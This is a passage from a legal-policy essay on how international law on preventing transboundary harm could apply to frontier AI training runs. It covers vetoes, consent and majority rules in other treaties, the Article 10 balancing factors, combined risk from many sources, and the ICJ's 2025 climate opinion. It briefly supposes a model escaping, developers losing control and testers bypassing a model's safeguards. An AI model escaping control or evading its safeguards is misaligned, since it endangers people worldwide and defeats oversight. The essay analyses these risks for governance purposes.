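The threat of liability gives A no reason to be careful with the run in the example. Suppose the most A could pay is $10 trillion. A one in 10,000 chance of paying that is an expected cost of $1 billion. The expected loss of life outside A is about 800,000, so A would expect to pay $1,250 for each expected death. Even that figure is too high, because the disaster would kill everyone who could claim the money. A's expected payment is therefore zero.

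A would be acting at its own risk in the sense that its own people would die too. But a government that counted only its own citizens would ignore most of the deaths and be free to accept the danger on behalf of people who had refused it.

### The case against 192 vetoes

Giving every affected state a veto would create a different problem, because states could block a run for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose each of the 192 states had a 1% chance of doing so and decided independently. The chance that all of them would consent is 0.99^192, or about 15%. With a 5% chance of refusal, all 192 would consent about once in 19,000 attempts. Real governments do not decide independently, but the calculation shows that even a small chance of refusal by each state could block nearly every run.

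Some states would refuse consent to get something in return. A government that cared little about AI could trade its consent for aid, weapons or votes at the UN. The United States and China could also block each other's training runs indefinitely. A permanent ban that depended on rivalry would stop safe runs along with dangerous ones, though people who want frontier training to stop might welcome it. It would also deny every other country the benefits of a safe model, such as new medicines or more secure software.

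Defenders of the present rule can add that due diligence already requires much stricter safeguards for a potentially catastrophic training run than for a pulp mill. This answers the charge that the Articles treat the two activities alike, but it does little for affected states that want to stop a breach before it happens, because A, the source state, itself judges whether it has met the stricter standard.

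The ILC's reasons for denying affected states a veto remain strong for ordinary activities, and a universal veto would be unworkable even for extraordinary ones. But the usual alternative, in which the source state decides and other states seek a remedy after harm occurs, assumes that the harm will leave them able to do so. In other fields, states have used several rules that fall between these two approaches.

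### Consent rules in other treaties

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international shipments of hazardous waste. The exporting state must notify the importing state in writing and may not let the shipment begin until the importing state has consented in writing. This veto works well because each importing government decides only about waste entering its own territory, and its refusal does not prevent another country from accepting the shipment. A government could have a similar right to refuse the sale of a foreign AI model in its territory, but that would not protect its people from a pathogen designed with the model elsewhere.

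The 29 states with decision-making rights in the Antarctic system decide by consensus, which tends to preserve whatever rule is already in place. A 1988 convention would have allowed mining in parts of Antarctica if the states in its governing commission agreed by consensus, but Australia and France refused to join it and it never took effect. In 1991 the states banned mining. In the fisheries commission for the surrounding ocean, China and Russia have used the consensus requirement to block new marine reserves, so fishing continues in the proposed areas. For AI, a consensus requirement would restrain developers only if training above a certain level were forbidden until states agreed to permit it.

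The 1991 protocol that banned mining in Antarctica also has a longer waiting period than Article 8. A state planning an activity with more than a minor impact on the Antarctic environment must circulate a draft assessment and let the other states consider it at their annual meeting. This can delay the decision by up to 15 months, after which the state decides for itself.

Majority voting prevents one state from blocking all the others. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, if it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits also bind the states that voted against them. The International Seabed Authority goes further by deciding on individual projects. Pemmaraju explains that companies need its licence to explore or mine the deep seabed. Once the Authority's expert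 commission recommends a project, the 36-member council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in each of the council's groups of states.

| Rule | Who can stop a project | Main problem for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Only the state of origin | Affected states can delay but not refuse |
| Basel Convention | The importing state, for its own territory | Harm can arrive without an import |
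| Antarctic consensus | Any state with decision-making rights, if the default is a ban | One state can block everything |
| Seabed Authority | Two-thirds of the council, with a majority in each group | The state of origin must first give up the final decision |

The Seabed Authority's rule comes closest to what a shared risk seems to need, because under it no single state can approve a dangerous project or block a safe one. But the rule covers seabed that no country owns, whereas data centres stand on a state's territory. Even for the seabed, the United States never joined the treaty that created the Authority, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining there.

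The ILC dissent of 1998 suggests a smaller change, under which A would still make the final decision, but only after an impartial commission had reported. To stop one hostile government from forcing endless inquiries, a treaty could require a request from, say, 20 affected states and give the commission six months to report. In the timetable above, A could then authorize the run in month 16. A government that overruled the commission's findings would find it much harder to claim afterwards that it had exercised due diligence.

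## What happens to the balance of interests when many states run the same risky activity?

Article 10 lists six factors that states must weigh in their consultations to reach an equitable balance of interests. The International Law Commission (ILC) meant the factors to help governments compare costs and benefits. It did not rank them, and it let governments add others. The list suits a project in one state that may harm other states. It fits frontier AI less well, because rival states carry out the same activity at the same time and each one's decision depends on what the others do.

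### The factors applied to frontier AI

Factor (a) compares the degree of risk with the means of preventing or repairing the harm, so a government can justify a fairly high risk if it has good safeguards or could repair the damage. Hospitals can restore their computers after a cyberattack, but deaths in a pandemic are irreversible, so only prevention counts for harms of that kind. People who agree that the danger is serious disagree about whether adequate safeguards exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would take many years of slower development. Factor (a) favours a well-protected training run if Amodei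 is right, but if Lifland is right it counts against every attempt to build much more capable models in the near future, however careful the developer.

Factor (b) compares the activity's social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin with the potential harm to affected states. A frontier model could bring state A new medicines and a profitable industry. But much of the advantage governments seek from frontier AI is a lead over their rivals. Amodei, for instance, argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. Such a lead is hard to classify as a "social, economic and technical" advantage, and it benefits A only because it disadvantages its rival, state B. In consultations between the two, B would hardly accept that lead as a reason to tolerate the risk.

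Factor (c) applies the same comparison as factor (a) to the environment, and the Netherlands complained in 2000 that the distinction between them was unclear. An engineered pathogen could wipe out livestock or wild species, but the factor matters for AI mainly because the ILC used it to discuss precaution, the principle that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The ILC also cited a 1997 judgment in which the ICJ invited Hungary and Slovakia to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of a power plant on the Danube. A government that had approved one model might similarly have to reconsider when tests of a later model revealed new dangers.

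Factor (d) concerns who will contribute to the cost of prevention. In comments to the United Nations in 2000, Britain objected that the draft seemed to let the source state choose whether to comply with Article 3 in full. France asked whether the draft might make affected states pay merely because they were richer. The commentary largely meets the British objection, because it assigns the basic cost to the operator or the source state. Affected states mostly contribute when they want more protection than the source state considers essential.

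Cost-sharing becomes harder as the number of affected states grows. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost 50 and reduce the expected harm to each of 192 affected states by 0.5, or by 96 altogether. No state would pay 50 to save 0.5. All would gain if each paid about 0.26, but each would gain more if the other 191 paid instead.

Factor (e) compares the activity's economic viability with the cost of prevention, which should not be so high that it makes the activity unviable. The leading developers can afford extensive prevention. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Competition threatens these developers more than expense does. A developer that ran a three-month safety test might lose little if every rival had to run it too, but many customers if no rival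 did.

Factor (e) also directs states to consider carrying out the activity elsewhere or replacing it with something safer. Moving a pesticide plant 100 kilometres inland could protect B completely, but moving a training run to another country would not change a risk that all states share. Replacement is more promising, because a hospital that wants help with X-rays, for example, may not need a model that can also write malware.

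### One project and 192 affected states

Suppose a project brings its state a benefit of 100 and causes an expected harm of 1 to each of 192 other states, where expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Assume that everyone measures benefits and harms in the same unit and that the project doesn't benefit the other states. The project passes by 100 to 1 if its benefit is weighed against the harm to any one of those states. But the harm to all of them adds up to 192, so the project fails when they are counted together, and it leaves the world worse off by 92.

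Article 10 allows governments to count the total harm to all the states likely to be affected. Factor (b) refers to harm to "the State likely to be affected", but that term can cover several states, and the commentary on factor (b) uses the plural. The article also covers "all relevant factors and circumstances", which surely include the number of countries in danger.

A government that preferred to compare 100 with 1 would also have some support. To explain factor (b), the ILC quoted a 1927 German court decision in a dispute over the Danube between Württemberg and Prussia on one side and Baden on the other. The court compared the advantage gained "by the one" with the injury caused "to the other". Article 10 does not expressly require the source state to add up the harm, so it could present the same favourable comparison at 192 separate meetings. The wider reading is better because the assessment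 under Article 7 must cover the harm to all 192 states.

The total includes only states that face a risk of significant harm. In its commentary to Article 2, the ILC called the effects that states have on each other below that level "tolerable". If hostile software caused a two-minute power cut in every country, the worldwide harm might be large, but perhaps no single state would suffer significant harm, and legally there would then be nothing to add up. This threshold doesn't exclude the risk of a global catastrophe, because the harm to each country would be disastrous.

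Adding up the effects on all states can also help the source state. Factor (b) mentions only the advantages to the state of origin, but other countries may benefit from the finished model. If each of the 192 other countries gained 0.5, the total benefit would be 196 (100 + 96) against a harm of 192, and the project would narrowly pass. A government that counts the benefits its model will bring to other countries, such as new medicines, has little basis for objecting when those countries count their combined risk.

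### Ten states with the same programme

Adding up the harm from one project does not solve the problem when several states run similar ones. Suppose that ten states can each start an AI programme. Each programme gives the state running it a benefit of 10 and causes an expected harm of 2 to each of the ten states, including its own. Assume that the harms add up and that a state's benefit does not depend on how many others have programmes.

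| Programmes running | Result for each state with a programme | Result for each state without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +8 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 9 | −8 | −18 |
| 10 | −10 | – |

Each state is 8 better off if it runs its own programme, whatever the others do. But if all ten run one, each receives 10 and suffers 20, leaving it 10 worse off than if nobody had started. A state that holds back while the other nine go ahead loses 18, the worst outcome of all.

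Under Article 10, the balance of interests favours A's programme by 10 to 2 against any one of the other nine states, but goes against it by 18 to 10 when all nine are counted together. If the states counted the total, they would conclude that none of the programmes was justified. A would still continue, because affected states have no veto and A would lose 8 by giving up its programme alone. It would have a good reason to stop only if enough of the others stopped too, and consultations about A's programme do not by themselves cover the other nine programmes.

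The open wording of Article 10 would let State A offer to cancel its programme if the others cancelled theirs. The agreement would not need to include all ten states. If six stopped together, each of them would lose 8 instead of 10, even if the other four carried on. But those four would each gain 2, so each of the six would be tempted to restart its own programme.

Frontier AI may be easier to deal with than this because there are few sources at present, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them. But it may be harder if part of the gain comes from being ahead of rivals. If half of each state's gain of 10 came from this lead, that half would disappear once every state had a programme, and each would lose 15 instead of 10. They would then have even more to gain from an agreement, but the first to break it would still get the full 10.

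### Many small chances of the same disaster

The risk that a state's own people face also depends on how many other states run the same activity. Suppose that each source has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period, and that these chances are independent. With *n* sources, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The right-hand column shows this chance if competition led every source to cut corners, doubling its individual risk to 2%.

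| Sources | Combined risk at 1% each | Combined risk at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 33.2% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If every developer used the same flawed training method, their models might all fail in the same circumstances or not at all, and the combined risk could stay close to 1%. But companies also make different mistakes, and a thief needs to find only one company with poor security.

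If twenty states ran the activity, each could truthfully report a risk of 1% while the combined risk was 18.2%. To lower the combined risk to 1%, each state would have to cut its own to about 0.05%. Since each assesses only its own activity under Article 7, they might all fail to notice that precautions adequate for a single source left each state's risk twenty times too high.

In 2000, Britain assumed that the Articles did not cover activities that each had a minimal effect across the border but together caused harm. It suggested that, if this was correct, Article 1 should refer to "any activity". The ILC kept the plural "activities", which leaves the point open, but the narrow assessment in Article 7 supports Britain's assumption.

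Each training run in the table still falls under the Articles individually, because a 1% chance of a global catastrophe is a low probability of disastrous harm. The assumption matters more for people who modify or run models that others have trained. Suppose 10,000 groups each ran a modified model with a one in a million chance of setting off a catastrophe. Together they would create a risk of about 1%, as much as one of the training runs. But the ILC did not want its duties to apply to "virtually any activity", so a government could argue that a one in a million risk was too small to count. If every government argued this successfully, nobody would have to assess the risk.

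### Standards of prevention among rivals

Factor (f) compares the source state's standards with those the affected state applies to "the same or comparable activities", and with regional or international practice. The ILC reasoned that the affected state could not usually expect the source state to take much stricter precautions than the affected state required at home. When two neighbours both have pesticide plants, this comparison is a sensible check on hypocrisy.

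Between AI rivals, factor (f) can protect weak rules on both sides. Suppose A lets its developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, without outside inspectors. B objects, and A replies that B's developers test their own models too. When A objects to a training run in B, it gets the same reply. Both replies are accurate, and neither government has to change its rules. The people of C, which has no AI developers, are exposed to the models of both. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom among companies. Factor (f) could give governments a legal argument for joining that race. France seems to have seen a similar danger in 1999, when it wrote that factors (c) and (f) together should not lower the threshold of prevention.

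The commentary gives a partial answer. It says factor (f) is not "in itself conclusive". For example, a highly developed source state may have to follow its own strict laws even if the affected states have weaker ones. That example fits the United States and China, the leaders in AI, but it covers only laws a government has already passed.

The reference to international practice is more useful to C. The International Law Commission says that international standards are particularly relevant when the states concerned have none of their own, so A could not dismiss C's objections by pointing out that C had never regulated a frontier developer. But governments have so far agreed on few detailed standards for frontier training, so C has little to cite.

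Article 3 offers a better answer to mutual laxity. Its commentary says that states must take "unilateral measures" to prevent harm, so state A must meet the standard whether or not state B does. The *Alabama* tribunal similarly criticised Britain for appealing to its ordinary domestic practice. If a state cannot excuse itself by citing its own weak laws, it should not be able to do so by citing a rival's.

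Some governments nevertheless asked whether the balance of interests diluted due diligence. According to a United Nations record of the ILC's work in 2000, Pemmaraju replied that the balance defined the duty in a mutually acceptable way and did not subtract from it. This is reassuring when the only states in danger are those that accept the definition. A and B might accept a standard that C would reject, so C would need to join the consultations on both programmes.

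Factor (f) can also raise standards. B can deflect A's complaints only while A's own rules are weak. If A required outside inspections, it could fairly demand them of B, and it has a strong reason to want them there because B's models endanger A's people too. Rivals exposed to each other's risks therefore have a motive for restraint that the upstream owner of a pesticide plant lacks.

Amodei believes something similar already happens among companies and calls it a "race to the top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this can work but points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front of AI development to have this influence, which also encourages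 its rivals to move faster. A state that tightened its rules while expanding its AI programme would likewise encourage its rivals to do both.

### Established producers and latecomers

Turkey complained that the rules would burden latecomers more than established producers, and the same complaint applies to AI. The ILC's remedy was to require authorization for existing activities too, a rule that follows a Dutch proposal almost word for word. But the commentary lets the state of origin decide whether an existing activity must stop while the operator applies. An old chemical plant might therefore keep producing during the review, while a new one in a poorer country waited for its first permit.

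This advantage is smaller in AI than in heavy industry. A steelworks can run for decades on an old permit, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months and its developer must train another. The United States and China would therefore have to repeat the procedure for each new generation of models, but they would keep the chips, the data and the revenue from earlier ones.

Turkey's complaint becomes much stronger if governments try to limit the combined risk. Suppose they set a limit of 5% and five established producers each carry a risk of 1%. Their combined risk is 4.9%, just under the limit. A sixth country with an equally safe programme would break the limit by raising the combined risk to 5.9%. All six could stay within it if each reduced its risk to about 0.85%, but the first five would have to pay for extra safeguards to make room for a competitor.

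It would be safer for richer states to help latecomers pay for prevention, as factor (d) allows, than for latecomers to have weaker safety standards. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration, which the ILC quotes, accepts that some countries' standards may be too costly for others, in particular developing countries. But weaker standards for frontier AI would expose everyone to the risk, whereas weaker standards for a village workshop mostly affect the village.

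### What a rival learns from a notification

Article 8 requires the state of origin to send affected states the technical information behind its assessment. This is fairly safe for a pesticide plant, because the plans of a storage tank give B no reason to build a more dangerous one. A thorough assessment of a frontier model might describe how the developer trained it, which dangerous tasks it can perform and how testers bypassed its safeguards. A rival could use the training methods to catch up, and criminals could use the rest. If 192 governments received this information, it would probably leak.

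Notification could then increase the risk it was meant to reduce. In the example with a 1% risk per source, information that enabled a sixth country to start a programme would raise the combined risk from 4.9% to 5.9%. To offset this, the notification would have to lead to safeguards that cut the combined risk by almost one percentage point.

The ILC foresaw part of the problem. It considered it "highly probable" that some hazardous activities would use sophisticated technology that domestic law protects, so Article 14 lets states withhold industrial secrets as well as national security information. The exception covers the original notification, the information that states exchange during the activity, and the information they give to the public. The ILC noted that domestic law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret, so the source state can largely decide through its own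 legislation how much its rivals may see.

A could reveal quite a lot without giving away dangerous details. It could report that the model helped untrained people with a step in making a pathogen without naming the step, and describe how well it guarded the model's weights without publishing the building's layout. But B could not check a claimed risk of 1% without seeing the tests behind it. Rivals have reason to suspect each other of understating the danger to keep a project going, or of overstating it to slow down a competitor. Article 14 relies on good faith, and the governments whose programmes matter most will have the least good faith towards each other.

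Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline suits rivals because a government can warn that a model has escaped without revealing how it was trained. Like Article 17, however, the hotline deals with emergencies and gives neither country a say before training begins.

The timing of a notification also matters to rivals. ABC News cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If only the United States observed the six-month wait in Article 8, a single notification might appear to use up between half and all of its lead, but neither country would fall behind if both observed it. A long wait could also make the assessment out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance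 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Anthropic's training delay

Waiting may have smaller drawbacks and smaller benefits than this comparison suggests, because a developer can do other work in the meantime. Anthropic provided some evidence on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company mainly wanted to guard the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, which means making its behaviour match human intentions. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

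Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The model forecasts a process that nobody has observed before, so the exact number deserves little confidence. But a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and its competitors haven't stopped.

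The estimate does not isolate how much of the delay's weakness comes from acting alone, because the delay was also only a partial halt. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland predicts that this shorter wait would achieve more if it continued throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

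Amodei proposes that the law require waits of 60 to 90 days. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slower development might gain a year or two, much longer than either delay.

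The six weeks could achieve more than postponement. If Anthropic were one of five sources with a 1% risk each and used the time to halve its own risk, the combined risk would fall from 4.9% to 4.4%. Everyone would benefit, and most of the remaining risk would come from developers who had done nothing. Restraint may also cost less than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

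Amodei still rejects stopping altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. A commenter called RogerDearnaley put numbers on this reasoning in a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the outcome has an 80% chance of being good when a careful developer moves fast, and a 60% chance when someone else does, the careful developer makes things worse by stopping alone. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but any developer that considers itself the careful one can use it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Governments cannot use this excuse under Article 3, because A's duty to take precautions does not depend on whether B would have trained a similar model anyway.

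People who disagree about how far AI development should slow down largely agree that companies need to act together. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A report described by Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. It proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together, with verification. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

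Verification matters even for a delay as modest as Anthropic's. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, and neither could a rival government deciding whether to match the delay.

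## Does the law on climate change solve the problem of many sources and many victims?

Every country gains from its own greenhouse gas emissions and suffers from everyone else's, much like the ten states with rival AI programmes. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change, and what follows if they fail. The Court answered on 23 July 2025 (full text in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The opinion is not binding, as China Daily noted, but governments and other courts give great weight to the ICJ's statements on customary law. It deals with several problems that the Prevention Articles leave open when a risk has many sources. Whether it does so for AI is less certain, because the judges relied heavily on facts about greenhouse gases.

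### The Court's answer on climate change

The Court built on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and held that the customary duty of prevention extends to global environmental concerns. It rejected the argument, made by some governments, that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another and that climate change is different because it is cumulative and global.

The passage on cumulative harm is the most useful one for AI. The Court held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined effect of activities in several states, even if each state's share of the responsibility is hard to determine. States must therefore assess the possible cumulative effects of their current and planned activities. Article 7 of the Prevention Articles lets each government assess its own AI programme in isolation. Under the Court's approach, it would also have to take other states' programmes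 into account.

The Court also suggested that states may do this by using general procedures that cover many activities at once and assessing particularly significant projects separately. A government could similarly assess its whole AI industry every year and its largest training runs individually.

The Court described the required standard of due diligence as "stringent" because science has established the risk beyond dispute and the risk threatens every state. As under the Prevention Articles, richer countries must do more, and the standard rises as a country develops. A government must also actively look for the scientific information it needs, though its failure to act may not be a breach if it lacks the means to obtain or use that information.

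The Court did not explain how a judge should decide whether a government has met this standard. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, infers a possible method from what the Court wrote. A court could list the steps that a diligent government would normally take, such as setting targets, adopting policies that match them and requiring impact assessments. If a government repeatedly failed to take such steps, the court would presume a breach unless the government could show otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights did something similar in 2024, when it relied on several critical gaps in Switzerland's climate policy. Judges could instead calculate each country's fair share of the global effort. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered a 25% cut in emissions, but few courts have followed it.

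Mayer's method would suit AI better than a calculation of fair shares. Judges could decide whether a government has a licensing law, whether anyone enforces it, and whether officials read the safety assessments they receive, but they could not sensibly decide whether a training run has a one in 1,000 or a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

The Court went furthest beyond the Prevention Articles on cooperation. Because uncoordinated efforts by individual states may achieve little, states have a customary duty to cooperate as well as a duty to prevent harm. They must try in good faith to find suitable forms of collective action, though they do not have to conclude a treaty. They must also consider whether existing agreements still serve their purpose. Such a duty could lead A and B to discuss a shared limit on training, which the Articles never require, but they could negotiate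 in good faith for years without reaching an agreement.

The Court was more cautious than the ILC about notification. It said that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult, and it set no waiting period. States that fear AI would therefore still want the six-month waiting period in Article 8.

Two other international courts have given opinions on climate change. In 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to cover greenhouse gases as a form of ocean pollution. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, reads this opinion as especially demanding. On this reading, states need not succeed in preventing the damage, but they must adopt and carry out every necessary measure, not merely try to. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in 2025 by classing the ban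 on irreversible damage to the climate and the environment as a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by treaty. The ICJ did not do this. A ban on irreversible damage would appeal to states worried about AI, but neither the United States nor China is a party to the American Convention on Human Rights.

### Who may complain about a breach

For the consequences of a breach, the ICJ turned to the Articles on State Responsibility, which the ILC also adopted in 2001 and which apply to violations of international law in general (International Law Commission, 2007). They distinguish between injured states, defined in Article 42, and other states that may complain on behalf of a wider group under Article 48.

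| | Injured state (Article 42) | Any other state (Article 48) |
|---|---|---|
| What it must show | The source state owed the duty to it individually, or the breach affects it specially | The duty protects a collective interest of a group it belongs to, or the source state owes it to the international community as a whole |
| Can it demand that the breach stop? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it claim compensation for itself? | Yes, for its own damage | No, only for the injured state or other beneficiaries |
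| Can it retaliate by suspending its own obligations? | Yes, within limits | Unsettled |

This scheme is hard to apply to a shared risk. A state is "specially affected" only if the breach sets it apart from states in general, as when pollution of the high seas washes up on one country's beaches. On a literal reading, a breach that harmed every state equally might therefore leave no state specially affected.

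The difficulty disappears if the source state also owes the duty to each state individually. The International Law Commission gives the example of states on a shared river, which may owe each other such duties. Article 8 of the Prevention Articles seems to work the same way, because it requires A to notify B in particular. If A notifies no one, B and each of the other 191 states can complain as injured states.

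Article 42 also treats a state as injured if the breach radically changes the position of every other state bound by the same obligation. The International Law Commission has disarmament treaties in mind, since each party gives up its weapons only because the others do. An agreement to limit frontier training would probably also qualify. If one party secretly exceeded the limit, every other party could complain at once, without showing that the extra training had harmed anyone.

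Article 48 covers obligations *erga omnes*. The ICJ held that states' duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases are obligations of this kind, because all states share an interest in global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A landlocked country with a mild climate could therefore demand that a large emitter stop breaking the law. It could also ask the emitter to compensate a sinking island, but could not claim money for itself.

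### Responsibility shared by several states

Large emitters can argue that their own emissions made little difference. The Court accepted that the number of contributors makes it harder to determine what each one caused, but held that the ordinary rules can still be applied. Each injured state may make a separate claim against any state whose unlawful conduct contributed to the damage, without having to claim against all of them. The unlawful conduct is the government's failure to regulate, so it is no defence that private companies produced the emissions.

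The ICJ had dealt with a similar defence in a case about Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia, Britain and New Zealand had governed jointly. Nauru sued Australia alone over the damage from phosphate mining, and Australia objected that the other two governments were equally involved. In 1992 the Court let the case go ahead. Australia later settled by agreeing to pay Nauru's full claim in instalments, and the other two then contributed.

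Article 47 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers several states that commit the same wrongful act. AI disasters would more often involve separate failures by different states. For example, thieves might copy the model that a company from A trained in B because B had not required adequate security. A might then learn of the theft and keep it secret, and D might ignore a warning that criminals were running copies on its servers. According to the International Law Commission, each state in such a case is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations, so D's failure would not excuse B.

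The law is less clear about how much each would have to pay. Suppose the copies caused $90 billion of damage and the three governments were equally at fault. If liability is "joint and several", the victims can recover the whole $90 billion from B, which must then try to get $60 billion back from A and D. If a court divides the damage, B pays $30 billion, and the victims lose the rest unless they can also bring A and D before a court. The ILC declined to recognise joint and several liability as a general rule, though it noted that the treaty on damage from space objects imposes it when two states' objects collide and injure a third state. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), a proposal by legal scholars, also allow for it. But in a 2022 judgment on the war in the Congo, the ICJ said that a court should sometimes allocate part of the injury to each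 of those involved.

### Causation

A state can break the law without causing damage. The Court confirmed that causation matters only when a victim seeks reparation, meaning repair of the damage or money for it. The victim must then show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the unlawful conduct and its loss. Some governments had called such a link impossible to prove for climate change, while others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court rejected both positions. It said a victim must first show that climate change caused an event, such as a drought, and then show how much of the damage is due to a particular state's breach.

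The source of the damage might be easier to identify after an AI disaster than it is with climate change, because investigators might trace the damage to a single model. A regulator's files could show whether the government had ever inspected the developer.

The claim could still fail at the second step, because the victim must link its loss to the government's failure as well as to the model. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings. A government that licensed a dangerous model could similarly argue that the developer would have lost control of it even under strict supervision. This argument is stronger when less is known about how to make such models safe, so a government could more easily avoid paying compensation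 if it licensed a model that nobody understands. The victim's best answer would be that a diligent government would have refused the licence.

### Corfu Channel and harm outside the environment

The rule behind the 2025 opinion is older than environmental law. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania knew or should have known about them and did not warn the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

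This rule could help with the limit in Article 1 of the Prevention Articles, which covers only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. The Court did not ask what kind of activity had endangered the ships. Sulyok relies on the case to argue that states planning to alter the climate could not avoid the duty of prevention by claiming that the duty belongs to environmental law and their project to the law of technology. A government could make the same claim about AI, and the claim should fail for the same reason.

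*Corfu Channel* applies most directly once a government knows that something dangerous is on its territory. D would be in Albania's position once warned about the copies on its servers, and so would A once it learned of the theft. The case is a weaker basis for stopping a training run that has not begun. Mines in a shipping lane serve only to sink ships, whereas most training runs so far have produced useful products. A court would have to decide that licensing the run already violated other states' rights, although those states had not yet been harmed.

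### Differences between emissions and training runs

The Court's reasoning about many contributors does not depend on anything specific to carbon dioxide. If a government cannot excuse itself because other countries also burn coal, it should not be able to do so because they also train AI models. AI is the simpler case in one respect, because it has far fewer sources.

Other parts of the opinion are harder to transfer to AI. The judges called the standard of care stringent partly because the science was settled, and they treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. Governments have not given any assessment of AI risk comparable standing, and experts disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is large, small or negligible. A court could still require a good deal of care for frontier AI, but it would have to justify this by how bad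 the harm could be, since it could not call the danger indisputable.

Emissions are also measurable. The Court observed that scientists can determine each state's total contribution, past and present, and that governments have to report their emissions. A state's contribution to the danger from AI is a probability that nobody can measure, because the event has never occurred. Computing power is measurable but a poor substitute, because a careless developer with 10,000 chips may be more dangerous than a careful one with 100,000.

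Climate treaties also give judges a standard for assessing a government's conduct. The Court held that full compliance with them suggests, but does not prove, that a state is meeting its customary duties. A state outside the treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the burden of showing that its policies are adequate. Frontier AI has no such treaty, but a judge could still look at non-binding standards, which the Court considered relevant to due diligence, and at whether a government has kept its own promises.

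Extending *erga omnes* status to AI would be the boldest step. The Court based that status on the global commons, where AI would do little of its harm, but the category has never been limited to shared spaces. The ICJ's early examples were the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination, and it later added peoples' right to self-determination. The International Law Commission expected the list to change over time. A duty to prevent human extinction would seem to fit, though no court has recognised it as *erga omnes*.

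The United States rejects the Court's view of global harm even for climate change, and would presumably resist at least as firmly if another government applied that view to American AI companies.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by having aircraft constantly spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might limit global warming while countries reduce their emissions. It might also disrupt the monsoon, damage the ozone layer and worsen extreme weather in some regions. One state could do it alone, but it would affect every other state.

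Sulyok, writing before the ICJ gave its opinion, distinguishes three readings of the duty of prevention. Under the strictest, states may deploy the technology only if they are certain it will not harm other countries. Under the middle reading, they may deploy it with binding safeguards such as impact assessment, openness and caution. Under the weakest, they may deploy it if they try to limit the side effects and deal with the damage afterwards.

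She finds AI rules that resemble the two stronger readings. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI because they harm individuals, while the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI allows the technology if it respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

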